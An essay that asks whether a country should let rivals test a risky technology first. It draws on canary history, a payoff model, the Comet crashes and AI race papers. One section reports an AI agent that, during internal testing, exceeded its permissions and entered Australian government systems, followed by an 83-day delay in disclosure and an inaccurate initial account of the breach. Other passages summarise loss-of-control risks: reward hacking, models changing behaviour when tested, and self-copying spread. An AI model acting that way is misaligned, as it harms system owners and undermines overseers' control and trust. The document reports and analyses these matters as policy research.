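# Should a country let its rivals test a risky technology first? Waiting, free-riding and the canary in the coal mine

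## What letting a rival go first means, and how the mine canary worked

A country that wants a new technology but also fears it has to decide when to adopt it, as well as whether to. Other countries usually want it too, and if one of them builds or deploys it early, the rest can watch how the technology behaves before committing. Governments have faced this choice with reactors, aircraft and weapons, and now face it with artificial intelligence. People who favour waiting often compare the country that goes first to the canary that coal miners carried underground to detect poisonous gas.

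A government has four options. It can go first, developing or deploying the technology before any rival has shown how it behaves. It can follow closely by training engineers, buying equipment and perhaps building a prototype, then adopting the technology soon after a rival does. It can wait until the rival's experience has had time to reveal any problems. Or it can try to prevent all testing by treaty or moratorium, which is hard to do and makes most sense where one country's failed test would hurt others too. The second and third options are both forms of following, but the third involves a longer delay to learn more.

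The case for going first rests on first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power, income or position that comes from being first. The case against it is first-mover disadvantage, the burdens that fall on whoever is first and that followers avoid, such as accidents, false starts and the expense of research that others then copy. A follower who benefits from tests, safety work or disclosures that others pay for is free-riding. The term implies criticism, but free-riders usually give something up too, because they lose time while the rival bears the expense and accidents of the experiment.

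Much of the thinking about first and late movers concerns firms. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the advantages of each position for AI companies. The first company can patent or hide its inventions, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do. A later company can free-ride on the leader's research, knows more about the market, and faces more settled regulation. The paper cites work arguing that late movers often do better on balance. It acknowledges that first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent, but analyses the more pessimistic case in which the advantage is at least moderate.

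Only part of this applies to countries. Scarce chips and researchers matter to a state much as they do to a firm. Customer lock-in matters less, and no court stops an army from copying a rival's idea. States also fear, as firms mostly don't, that a rival that gets the technology first will use its lead to coerce them.

The comparison between a rival country and a canary has no recognised author. Advisor Perspectives' *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2026), a commentary that uses the phrase, describes the AI race between the United States and China as an arms race that neither side is willing to slow. If that description is right, neither government is holding back to watch the other. The best test of the comparison is what canaries did in mines, since there is no standard statement of it to assess.

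### How canaries came into the mines

In the 1890s the British Home Office asked John Scott Haldane, a Scottish physiologist at Oxford, to find out why men died in colliery explosions. He found that carbon monoxide, rather than the blast or burns, killed most of them. At Tylorstown, where an explosion killed 57 men and boys in 1896, most of the victims had survived the blast, according to the Physiological Society, and their blood was bright red, a mark of carbon monoxide poisoning. Haldane's *Report to the Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1896) covered Tylorstown and two other explosions, at Brancepeth and Micklefield. In his textbook *Respiration* (1922), he attributed about 95 per cent of underground deaths to carbon monoxide, but added that many of these men had burns they could hardly have survived anyway.

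Explosions in coal mines left behind a gas mixture that miners called afterdamp. A sample from experimental coal-dust explosions contained 8.6 per cent carbon monoxide, but the air that killed men contained far less because fresh air had mixed in. Haldane worked this out from the victims' blood. Carbon monoxide takes the place of oxygen on haemoglobin, the substance in blood that carries oxygen, and he found the blood about 80 per cent saturated with it, evenly throughout the body. When air contains more than about 2 per cent carbon monoxide, death comes before the blood can saturate evenly. The men had therefore died slowly, in air that still held plenty of oxygen.

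Because the poisoning was slow, rescuers could save some of the poisoned miners, but they had to enter the same air to do it. Carbon monoxide has no colour, taste or smell, and a miner's lamp keeps burning in it. A rescuer usually noticed nothing until he felt faint and his legs were giving way, and by then he could not walk back. According to Haldane, men in the early stages of poisoning also lose their judgement, so they grow reckless and refuse to turn round.

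In 1895 Haldane proposed that miners carry a small warm-blooded animal, such as a mouse or a small bird. *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* (Yant, Patty and colleagues, 1930) explains that these animals breathe much more air in proportion to their blood than people do, so carbon monoxide fills their haemoglobin sooner. According to Haldane, a concentration that took nearly an hour to affect a man at rest would affect a bird or mouse within about five minutes.

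Canaries were useful in mines because carbon monoxide affected them sooner than it affected men. They were not necessarily more sensitive to the gas, and Haldane thought that in the long run small animals were possibly rather less sensitive to it than men.

Mice were used to test for gas in mines before canaries were. *Progress in State Medicine* (1898), a column in the British journal *The Hospital*, described the mouse test after a disaster at the Snaefell mine on the Isle of Man. Thirty men were climbing down the ladders when they found it hard to breathe. They hurried back up, which made things worse because exertion makes a person absorb the gas faster. Nineteen died. The parties that later explored the mine took Dr Haldane's mice with them, and according to the column the test was of great service. Rats took twice as long as mice to react.

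Birds gradually became the preferred choice because their distress was easier to see. A mouse in bad air only grows more sluggish, whereas a bird in a small cage sways on its perch and then drops. Haldane still saw advantages in the mouse, which was easier to handle and less likely to die suddenly and leave the miner without a test. Experimenters at the US Bureau of Mines preferred the canary to mice, sparrows and pigeons because they considered it the most sensitive. The Bureau's Circular 14 of 1916, reprinted on a University of Pittsburgh page, adds that a canary taken quickly into good air after collapsing always recovers and can go back to work with no loss of sensitivity. Rescuers could save their breathing apparatus for the stretches that needed it, putting it on when the bird showed distress.

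By 1912 the Dominion Coal Company in Canada was keeping canaries at a rescue station, and British tunnelling companies used birds or mice widely in the First World War. In an old Canadian mining text reprinted by Not Your Grandfather's Mining, the canary falls from its perch "long before men are affected". Yant and colleagues, who measured the effect, were more cautious. They pointed out that the man is absorbing gas at the same time as the bird, and that the margin of time "is not very wide". Haldane's comparison of five minutes with an hour was for a man at rest, which rescuers are not. Harrington and Dyer (1921), in *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines*, reported that canaries quickly showed distress at 0.15 per cent carbon monoxide and mice at about 0.20 per cent, but that anything above 0.1 per cent quickly did serious harm to men doing hard work. Between 0.10 and 0.15 per cent,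 then, a working man could be harmed while his canary still looked well.

Yant and colleagues warned that an occasional canary tolerates more gas than other canaries and gives no sign until the men are already suffering, possibly seriously. Cold birds tended to sit quietly, which slowed their breathing and delayed the warning, so handlers tried to keep them active.

Harrington and Dyer were already testing an instrument in 1921, but mines kept using canaries. According to Nautilus' *When Canaries Actually Worked in Coal Mines* (2025), the birds were in service for nearly a century, and The Oxford Times reports that electronic detectors did not replace them until 1986.

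### Sentinels, animal and human

Biologists call an animal that warns people in this way a sentinel. It warns because it is more susceptible to a danger than people are, or is exposed to more of it. At Minamata in Japan, cats that ate fish contaminated with mercury developed convulsive fits before people fell ill, though nobody had put the cats there as sentinels. The review *Pets, Genuine Tools of Environmental Pollutant Detection* lists what a good sentinel needs. The animal must live close to people, resemble them in physiology, be at least as sensitive to the poison, and live long enough to show chronic effects as well as acute ones. A canary can reveal a gas that kills within an hour but not a dust that scars the lungs over twenty years, and this limit matters outside biology too.

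A sentinel worker is no more sensitive to a hazard than other people, but her job exposes her to it earlier or more heavily, so illness among such workers warns everyone else who may meet it. Britain had a rough system for collecting such warnings in the 1890s, since a law of 1895 required notification of certain industrial diseases. From the start of 1896 to the summer of 1898 the authorities received 1,030 reports of lead poisoning, 432 of them from lead glazes in the potteries, so they knew where to look. In August 1898 the Home Office raised the minimum age in the dangerous parts of the pottery industry to fourteen and required monthly medical inspection of women and young people.

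The same column in *The Hospital* describes how one such warning failed. The match manufacturer Bryant and May concealed a fatal case of phosphorus poisoning among its workers, one of twelve cases that never reached the authorities. A court convicted the firm and fined it £25 10s. The workers had fallen ill as sentinels do, but their employer had a reason to hide it.

A rival country is more like the match worker than the canary. Its people are no more fragile than anyone else's, and they meet the hazard first only because their government or companies chose to press ahead. In both cases, an organisation with its own interests stands between the harm and the people who might learn from it.

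### What made the canary useful

The canary worked as a warning for four reasons. It breathed the same gas as the miners, and the gas built up in its blood sooner than in theirs. Its distress was easy to see. Once the miners saw it, they could leave or put on breathing apparatus. And the bird's collapse did not harm them.

If any of these four conditions fails, the canary is useless or worse. A bird that breathes different air from the miners, or reacts as slowly as they do, gives no early warning. If the bird tolerates the gas, or is quiet in the cold, the miners keep walking. A warning also doesn't help miners who can no longer walk. Finally, if the bird's death set off an explosion, that would be a reason to keep birds out of mines.

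Each of these facts has a counterpart between countries. The rival's technology has to be similar enough to the follower's that the two share the same flaws, and the rival has to run into them in time to warn the follower. News of the failure has to get out. The follower still has to be able to decline the technology, which is doubtful once it has built its economy or army around the same design. The damage also has to stay within the rival's borders, unlike that from an accident with a contagious pathogen.

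The comparison also fails because a rival is competing with the country that waits. The canary gained nothing by going ahead, and the miners lost nothing by staying behind it. The bird had neither the motive nor the ability to hide its collapse, whereas a rival may conceal its failures or decide to wait too. Rescuers also chose the bird, the moment and the stretch of tunnel, and could repeat the test with the same bird the next day. A waiting country chooses none of this. Its rival tests what it wants, in the conditions that suit it, and goes ahead because it expects to come out better off. If that expectation is right, the country that waited has a stronger rival and very little to learn from.

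A rival government may volunteer to test a risky technology while the workers and citizens who bear the risk have no more say than the canary did. That is no reason for another country to make the same mistake, but it does count against any policy of hoping for an accident.

### A simple rule

A short calculation can combine the four facts about the canary with the rival's own ambitions. It uses made-up numbers and is not based on a published model, but it illustrates which quantities the choice depends on.

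| Symbol | Meaning | Base example |
|---|---|---|
| V | value of a sound technology, adopted at once | 100 |
| p | chance of a flaw: the probability that the technology does serious harm to those who adopt it | 0.1 |
| L | size of the harm: what the adopter loses if the technology is flawed | 400 |
| q | chance of a warning: the probability that, if there is a flaw, the follower learns of it from the rival's test in time | 0.8 |
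| s | shared harm: the fraction of the harm from a rival's failed test that also falls on the country that waited | 0 |
| r | chance that the rival tests while the country waits | 1 |
| D | cost of delay: what the country loses by adopting a sound technology later than it could have | 20 |

If the country goes first, it gains V with probability 1 − p, when the technology is sound, and loses L with probability p, when it is flawed. In the base example, its expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

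Now suppose the country waits. If the technology is sound, the country adopts it late and gains V − D. If the technology is flawed, the outcome depends on the rival. When the rival does not test, there is no warning, and the country eventually adopts and loses L, just as it would have by going first. When the rival does test, the country hears the warning with probability q, stays out and avoids losing L. It suffers the shared harm, s × L, either way. In the base example, the rival is sure to test and none of the harm spreads. Waiting therefore gains 0.9 × 80 = 72 from the cases where the technology is sound and loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 400 = 8 from the cases where it is flawed and the warning fails. The total is 64, compared with 50 for going first.

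Subtracting one course from the other gives the general rule. Waiting beats going first by

r·p·L·(q − s) − (1 − p)·D.

The first part is what waiting saves. Waiting helps only if the technology has a flaw (p) and the rival runs into it (r). The country then saves the part of L that the warning lets it avoid, minus the part that reaches it anyway. The second part is what the country loses by waiting. It loses this only if the technology turns out to be sound, because being late to a flawed technology does no harm. With the base numbers, waiting saves 32 and loses 18, for a net gain of 14.

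Because V has dropped out, a technology's immense value is no argument against waiting unless that value declines with time, and any such decline belongs in D. If s is as large as q, waiting is never worthwhile, however great the harm L. The margin of 14 is not large. It disappears if the cost of delay rises from 20 to about 36, if the chance that the rival tests falls to about 0.56, or if the chance of a warning falls to 0.45.

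The result depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the country adopts if no warning comes. This is sensible in the base example, because the rival has tested the technology and no warning has come, which cuts the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 2. If the rival never tested it, the lack of a warning is no evidence of safety, and a country that adopts anyway has delayed without learning anything.

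Another assumption is that the rival tests only if the country waits. Shared harm therefore counts against waiting, because going first prevents the rival's test and its fallout. If the rival will test regardless, the fallout arrives either way, so s drops out of the comparison and waiting looks better than it does under the rule.

The arithmetic also assumes that a sound technology never produces a false alarm and that a country going first loses all of L before it can stop. Careful first movers often lose less by starting with small trials, and a country that can do this should use a lower figure for its own loss from going first. The arithmetic also averages over outcomes, which is reasonable for a loss the country can recover from but a poor way to treat ruin.

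Following closely can be treated as a shorter wait, with a smaller D and usually a smaller q, because flaws have had less time to show. The rule can't assess an attempt to have nobody test, because it compares only waiting and going first. Suppose L is 1,000 and the harm spreads completely, so that s is 1, with the other numbers as before. Going first is then worth −10. Waiting is worth −48, because the country suffers the rival's accident in full and may later have its own. If nobody tests, each country gets zero, which is better for both than racing or waiting.

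## Find out whether the harm would stay with the country that goes first

A rival's accident may not stay within its borders, so the rule includes a term for shared harm (s). In the base example s is zero, and waiting beats going first by 14. The expected harm, p × L, is 40, so each 0.1 increase in s reduces that advantage by 4, and at s = 0.35 it disappears. In this example, a government that expected to escape about two-thirds of the harm from a rival's accident would still gain nothing by waiting.

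Nobody publishes figures for s, so an adviser has to estimate it by listing the ways the technology could fail, weighting each by its share of the expected harm, judging what fraction of that harm would reach a country that had stayed out, and adding up the weighted fractions. The expected harm from a failure is its chance multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 6,000 accounts for 6 of the 40 points in the base example, though a list of likely failures would probably leave it out.

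### Where each kind of damage lands

The harm from some AI failures stays almost entirely in the country where they happen. Suppose a government lets a model decide benefit claims, and the model wrongly refuses thousands of them. The people refused live in that country and its government pays the compensation, while other governments read about it. The canary comparison works well here, though a little harm may still reach other countries through shared suppliers or nervous investors. The comparison doesn't apply to a country that has already bought the same product, because that country isn't waiting.

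Harm from misuse crosses borders more easily. A model that helps criminals break into computers helps them attack targets anywhere, including in countries that refused to adopt it. More seriously, some analysts warn that AI could enable states or private groups to invent new biological weapons, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The canary comparison holds only in part. If attackers start with the country that went first, others may have time to fix the same weakness, but nobody can count on that order.

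A rival that succeeds can also harm other countries by leaving them subordinate to it. This harm belongs in the cost of delay (D), not in s, because it arises when the technology works. The canary comparison fails here because a healthy canary posed no threat to the miners.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop. If the system runs on one company's computers and cannot leave them, most of the damage may stay there. But Rendall and colleagues think that a sufficiently capable system that can copy itself elsewhere could spread through the internet as computer viruses do, or send its code to foreign governments with an offer of help. In that case s is close to 1, and the canary comparison fails because the follower is exposed to the same harm as the country that goes first.

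The table combines the three dangers that come from failure, with invented figures.

| Danger | Share of expected harm | Fraction reaching the country that waited | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in the adopter's own services | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Misuse that spreads abroad | 25% | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Loss of control | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.28 |

With s at 0.28, waiting is still better, but only by about 3. If ten points of the expected harm are moved from failures at home to loss of control, s rises to 0.375 and going first is better by 1. Most of the argument about s is therefore about how much weight to give the rare dangers that cross borders.

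### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the US company OpenAI opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had not released the model and was training and evaluating it internally, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model had trouble finding figures for a research task on government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and it exceeded its permissions. It reached internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient's records. OpenAI's models also entered systems at three other Australian public bodies.

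The harm was small, but it fell on a country that had no part in the test. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Investigators had found no wider compromise of the agency's network, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Australia still had to pay for a forensic investigation and a taskforce. It also had little say beforehand. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that the country had no federal oversight of AI models.

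Americans were affected too. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) lists university sites, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the places AI agents entered in the United States. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions only because it was reviewing its earlier work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models.

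OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company told the agency that runs the portal, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, a statement it later had to correct.

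OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he admitted the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and explained that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

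Counting victims gives a crude estimate of s. If the four Australian bodies are among those hundred or so organisations, Australia's share is below 4 per cent, which would barely change the choice in the base example. But in a count, a look at spending statistics weighs the same as a break-in at a company, and one country's share is weak evidence of what the rest of the world bore together. The incident is better evidence of how harm crosses borders than of how much does. An internal test in one country reached government systems in another before anyone had released a product, so a country can't keep s at zero by declining to buy.

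The incident is weak evidence for the worst kind of loss of control, because OpenAI's staff did not try and fail to stop the agent. They learned in August what it had done in June, and they saw no sign that it had kept any access.

### When no test is the best outcome

For an extreme danger, suppose L is 2,000, all of the harm spreads (s = 1), and the warning is certain (q = 1). The other numbers stay as in the base example.

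Going first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110. Waiting while a rival tests is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −128. If nobody tests, each country gets 0.

The warning in this example is perfect but has no value, because the country learns of the disaster by suffering it. Waiting scores 18 points worse than going first, which is the expected loss from delay. Both options are worse than doing nothing, which scores zero, but neither government can secure that zero unless the other also holds off. The two governments should therefore first ask whether anyone should run the test, whereas a government that applied the rule mechanically would conclude that it should race.

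The example is artificial, but two papers argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would have roughly the same structure.

### Why the racer is in danger too

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the case for racing using its own assumptions. Americans who want a crash programme usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions without defending them and ask what they imply for the country in the lead.

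Racing to get ahead could lead to war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to end up at the leader's mercy has reason to act first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the paper, describes China's choice as one between permanent subordination and military action. Rivals might not attack if they hadn't grasped the stakes, but then they wouldn't be racing and the leader would have no need to beat them. The leader might try to hide the project, but its energy use and building work would give it away. Rivals might also hold back because they expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

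The next danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its own makers if it escaped their control. The authors argue that if AI could give one country a decisive advantage, an escape would also be more likely. Nobody could gain such a lead unless AI improved extremely fast, and at that speed methods of control that worked on one system might fail on its successor before anyone could devise new ones. A race also shifts effort from control to capability.

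Finally, a system that obeyed its makers perfectly would put the few people who controlled it beyond the reach of courts and legislatures, so a democracy that won the race might stop being a democracy.

For a country thinking of letting its rival go first, the argument about war matters as much as the argument about control. A strike to stop the rival's project could start a conflict that draws in everyone, so s can be high even if the machine stays under control.

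The argument is weakest in its step from power to disobedience, because a very powerful system can still do what its operators want. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they call the probability high when they sum up that part of the argument. Their reasoning supports the weaker claim that loss of control is more likely in a race for decisive advantage than it would be otherwise. Readers who expect AI's military benefits to come gradually can reject the premise of a decisive advantage. But they then lose the main reason for a crash programme too, since rivals could keep pace with gradual change by developing their own systems.

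On this account, a well-informed state might still race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, ending in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk.

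The result in that example depends largely on treating defeat as no better than extinction. Suppose instead that dominance by a rival is a tenth as bad as extinction, and that China would keep control nine times in ten. The risk of holding back then falls to the equivalent of about 4 per cent, and the United States should not build. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom the paper quotes, went further. He thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere.

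The example also works only if an American system would stop a Chinese one from being built, or at least from doing harm, and if the American risk would stay at 10 per cent even when the Americans were rushing.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but that would contradict their explanation.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This threshold is low, but it depends on numbers chosen for illustration, and other models of an agreed halt give different thresholds.

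Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view of racing but put less weight on preventive war. They name three risks: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. They doubt that either superpower would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looked like harmless research, partly because politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They still think a government might risk an attack if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly, and that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could become more dangerous.

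They explain loss of control more fully. Developers train AI systems by rewarding a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers also largely don't know why a trained system behaves well, so it may behave differently in conditions they did not test. Some current models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even without malice, a system pursuing some other goal could harm people by using resources they need.

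A race makes these problems harder to solve by cutting the time for research on them, discouraging cooperation and encouraging secrecy. It also leaves the decision to the least cautious competitor. The paper cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aimed at human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If a country waits for its main rival to go first, somebody else may do so instead.

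### What the doubters change

Sceptics make two separate claims, that loss of control is unlikely and that it would not be global. These claims have different implications for whether a country should let a rival go first.

Several of the doubts appear in the triple-risk paper itself. It cites the philosopher David Thorstad and the blogger Tom Reed for what may be the strongest arguments against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI. The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against such a system. Other sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

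Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how probable the threat is. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The question included systems short of superintelligence, which might do only limited damage. The survey is therefore evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that s is 1.

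Suppose the sceptics are right that the chance of disaster is small. With L at 2,000 and the harm fully shared, going first is better than no test if p is below about 4.8 per cent. But waiting is still worse than going first whenever p is below 100 per cent, because a shared disaster can't serve as a warning. Someone who thinks loss of control is global but very unlikely therefore has a reason to go first rather than let a rival do so.

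Suppose instead that loss of control is still 10 per cent likely, but the harm is mostly local. If s is 0.2, waiting is worth 72 − 0.2 × 200 = 32, while going first is still worth −110. A rival's test is most useful in this case. Letting the rival test is better than no test until s reaches 0.36, and better than going first until s reaches 0.91. Between those two values, a country should let its rival go first if somebody must, but would prefer that nobody did.

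The strategy of waiting therefore depends most on the claim that the harm would stay local. Arguments that an AI could not disarm a nuclear power are relevant to how bad the worst case is, but they don't show that a system that escaped its operators would stay inside one country. The Medicare incident is a reason not to assume it would.

### If the rival will test regardless

If the rival will go ahead whatever anyone else does, waiting can't eliminate the risk of shared harm. That risk then drops out of the comparison between waiting and going ahead, but only for losses that add up, such as those from two separate accidents. It doesn't drop out for ruin, because a country can be ruined only once.

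If the flaw lies in the technology itself, the rival's test will cause the disaster whether or not a second country joins in, so the values remain −110 for joining and −128 for waiting. This is the best case for racing. If the flaw comes from how each builder does the work, every extra project adds another chance of disaster. Two independent projects at 10 per cent each give a 19 per cent chance that at least one fails. The value of joining is then 0.81 × 100 − 0.19 × 2,000 = −299, far worse than the −128 for staying out.

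AI probably carries both kinds of risk. Developers use similar training methods and may share the flaws of those methods, but haste and carelessness are specific to each developer. The more a second competitor makes the first hurry, the closer we get to the case where joining is worth −299.

A country in this position can still try to make the rival's test safer. In the example, cutting the chance of a flaw from 10 to 9 per cent is worth about 21 to the country that waits, more than its total expected loss from delay. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the problem of controlling AI, since no state gains when a rival loses control. They cite a Cold War precedent, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, some safety techniques also make a system more useful,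 so sharing them strengthens the competitor.

The country can also reduce how much of the harm reaches it. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites after an agent from Kwon's own company had got in. That advice is sound for misuse and for agents of modest ability, but better website security would make little difference against a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces.

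## Check that the warning would reach you

A country that waits gains nothing from a rival's accident unless it hears what went wrong, even if the accident stays inside the rival's borders. In the base example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a warning (q) falls below 0.45. Shared harm (s) raises that threshold by s. If s is 0.28, the figure from the invented table of dangers, q has to be above 0.73.

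An adviser can estimate q, the chance of a warning, by multiplying the chances of four steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. The harm has to appear while the follower is still waiting, and somebody has to disclose it. The people who hear of it have to understand the failure well enough to know whether their own version shares the fault. Then the government has to act, by staying out or changing the design.

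Multiplying these chances gives a lower figure than most people would guess. To reach the base example's 0.8, every step needs a chance of about 95 per cent. If every step has a chance of 82 per cent, the product is 0.45 and waiting has lost its advantage. A single weak step can have the same effect, since three steps at 95 per cent and one at 50 per cent give 0.43.

### What silence proves

A follower often hears nothing and has to decide what that means. Suppose a rival has tested 1,000 technologies like the one in the base example, of which 100 have a flaw and 900 are sound. If q is 0.8, the follower hears about 80 of the flawed ones and misses 20. It hears no bad news about the other 920 technologies, of which 20 are flawed, so the chance of a flaw after silence is 2.2 per cent, down from 10. If q is 0.4, the follower misses 60 flawed technologies out of 960, and the chance of a flaw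 is still about 6 per cent. In general, the chance of a flaw after silence is p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Whether 6 per cent is low enough depends on how large the harm would be. A country that adopts after silence gains 80 if the technology is sound and loses L if it isn't. With q at 0.8, adopting is worthwhile as long as L is below 3,600, but with q at 0.4 the limit is 1,200. A government that fears a loss of 2,000 should therefore adopt after silence from an open rival, but not from a secretive one.

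How reassuring a rival's silence is depends only on whether the follower would have heard and understood a warning, so the step of acting on it can be left out. A follower that is only half sure the rival ran the test should use half of q. Silence from an open rival that may not have tested anything may therefore be no more reassuring than silence from a secretive one that has.

Silence also means little until the technology has been in use long enough to fail. Two older cases show how long that can take.

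### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a storm after leaving Calcutta, killing 43 people. On 10 January 1954 another fell into the sea off Elba with 35 on board, and on 8 April a third crashed near Naples with 21.

Each flight at altitude stretches a pressurised cabin, and enough flights crack the metal, a process engineers call fatigue. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights by July 1953. The aircraft lost off Naples had made 900 and the one lost off Elba 1,290. A rival studying the Comet's first year of service would have seen mostly cabins that had not flown enough to fail.

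The first crash did not reveal the cause. An Indian court blamed the storm, or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it, and the British inquiry later saw no sufficient reason to doubt that finding. After the Elba crash, de Havilland modified every part its engineers suspected, but they had not suspected fatigue in the cabin. The fleet returned to service on 23 March 1954, and the Naples crash followed sixteen days later.

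De Havilland trusted the Comet's cabin because of a test that overstated its resistance to fatigue. Its engineers had raised a test section to as much as twice the normal pressure about 30 times, and then to slightly more than normal pressure another 2,000 times. In 1953, when regulators began to worry about fatigue in cabins, the company applied normal pressure to the same section about 16,000 more times before it cracked at the corner of a window. That was well above the 10,000 flights it expected an aircraft to make. The US Federal Aviation Administration's history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that the early high pressures had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in airline service had received that treatment.

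Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, found the fault by putting a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights in a tank of water and repeatedly raising and lowering its cabin pressure. After another 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split at the corner of a squarish window. Meanwhile, the Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras and recovered the piece of wreckage where the first crack had started.

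Britain made its findings on the Comet airliner crashes public. In 1954 Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that British science had explained the losses "without excuse or coverup", and the N.Z. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* carried testimony from the London hearings to New Zealand within days. Representatives of Italy and South Africa attended the inquiry, and the government sold its report for eight shillings. Concealment would have been difficult anyway, because the dead were airline passengers and the wreckage lay off another country's coast.

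In February 1955 the minister responsible accepted all the court's recommendations. He told Parliament that new pressurised aircraft would generally have to pass a tank test like Farnborough's (Hansard, 1955). The British rules of July 1956 required the fatigue test to use a cabin that had not already been through strength tests, because reusing one had misled de Havilland.

By then the followers had made good progress. Boeing's jet prototype had first flown in July 1954, while the Farnborough team was still at work, and Douglas announced its DC-8 in mid-1955, after the findings were public. Both companies could build airliners knowing what had caused the crashes. Boeing designed its 707 to be "fail-safe", so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load and the structure would stop the crack from spreading. De Havilland had relied on retiring each part after a period that tests had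 shown to be safe. The FAA says the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised cabins fatigue, but doesn't claim that Boeing took the fail-safe idea from it.

The Comet returned to airline service in 1958, four years after its grounding, and the 707 and DC-8 each outsold it several times over. They were also larger and better suited to long routes, so the crashes alone don't explain the result. Boeing's success is also poor evidence for doing nothing while a rival goes first. The company had committed itself to a jet before anyone knew why the Comets were breaking up, and it benefited from the warning because it already had a design that it could still change.

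The simple rule leaves out part of that benefit because it assumes that a country that hears a warning stays out for good and gains nothing. But the Comet's fault was in its cabin, and a follower that understood this could still build jets. If a warning lets the follower repair the flaw at little cost and adopt late, for a gain of 80, waiting beats going first in the base example whenever q is above about 0.38, rather than 0.45.

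### The vinyl chloride workers

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC, the plastic in pipes and flooring. The chemical company B.F. Goodrich began using it at a plant near Louisville, Kentucky, in 1938. Between 1967 and 1973 doctors found angiosarcoma of the liver, a rare cancer, in four men from one section of the plant, which employed about 270 people. The whole United States had only about 25 cases a year, according to the CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974).

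The men had worked with the chemical for 14 to 27 years before they fell ill, the first of the four in January 1964. A foreign government that had watched the plant from its opening would have seen 26 years without such a case and waited 36 years for a public report.

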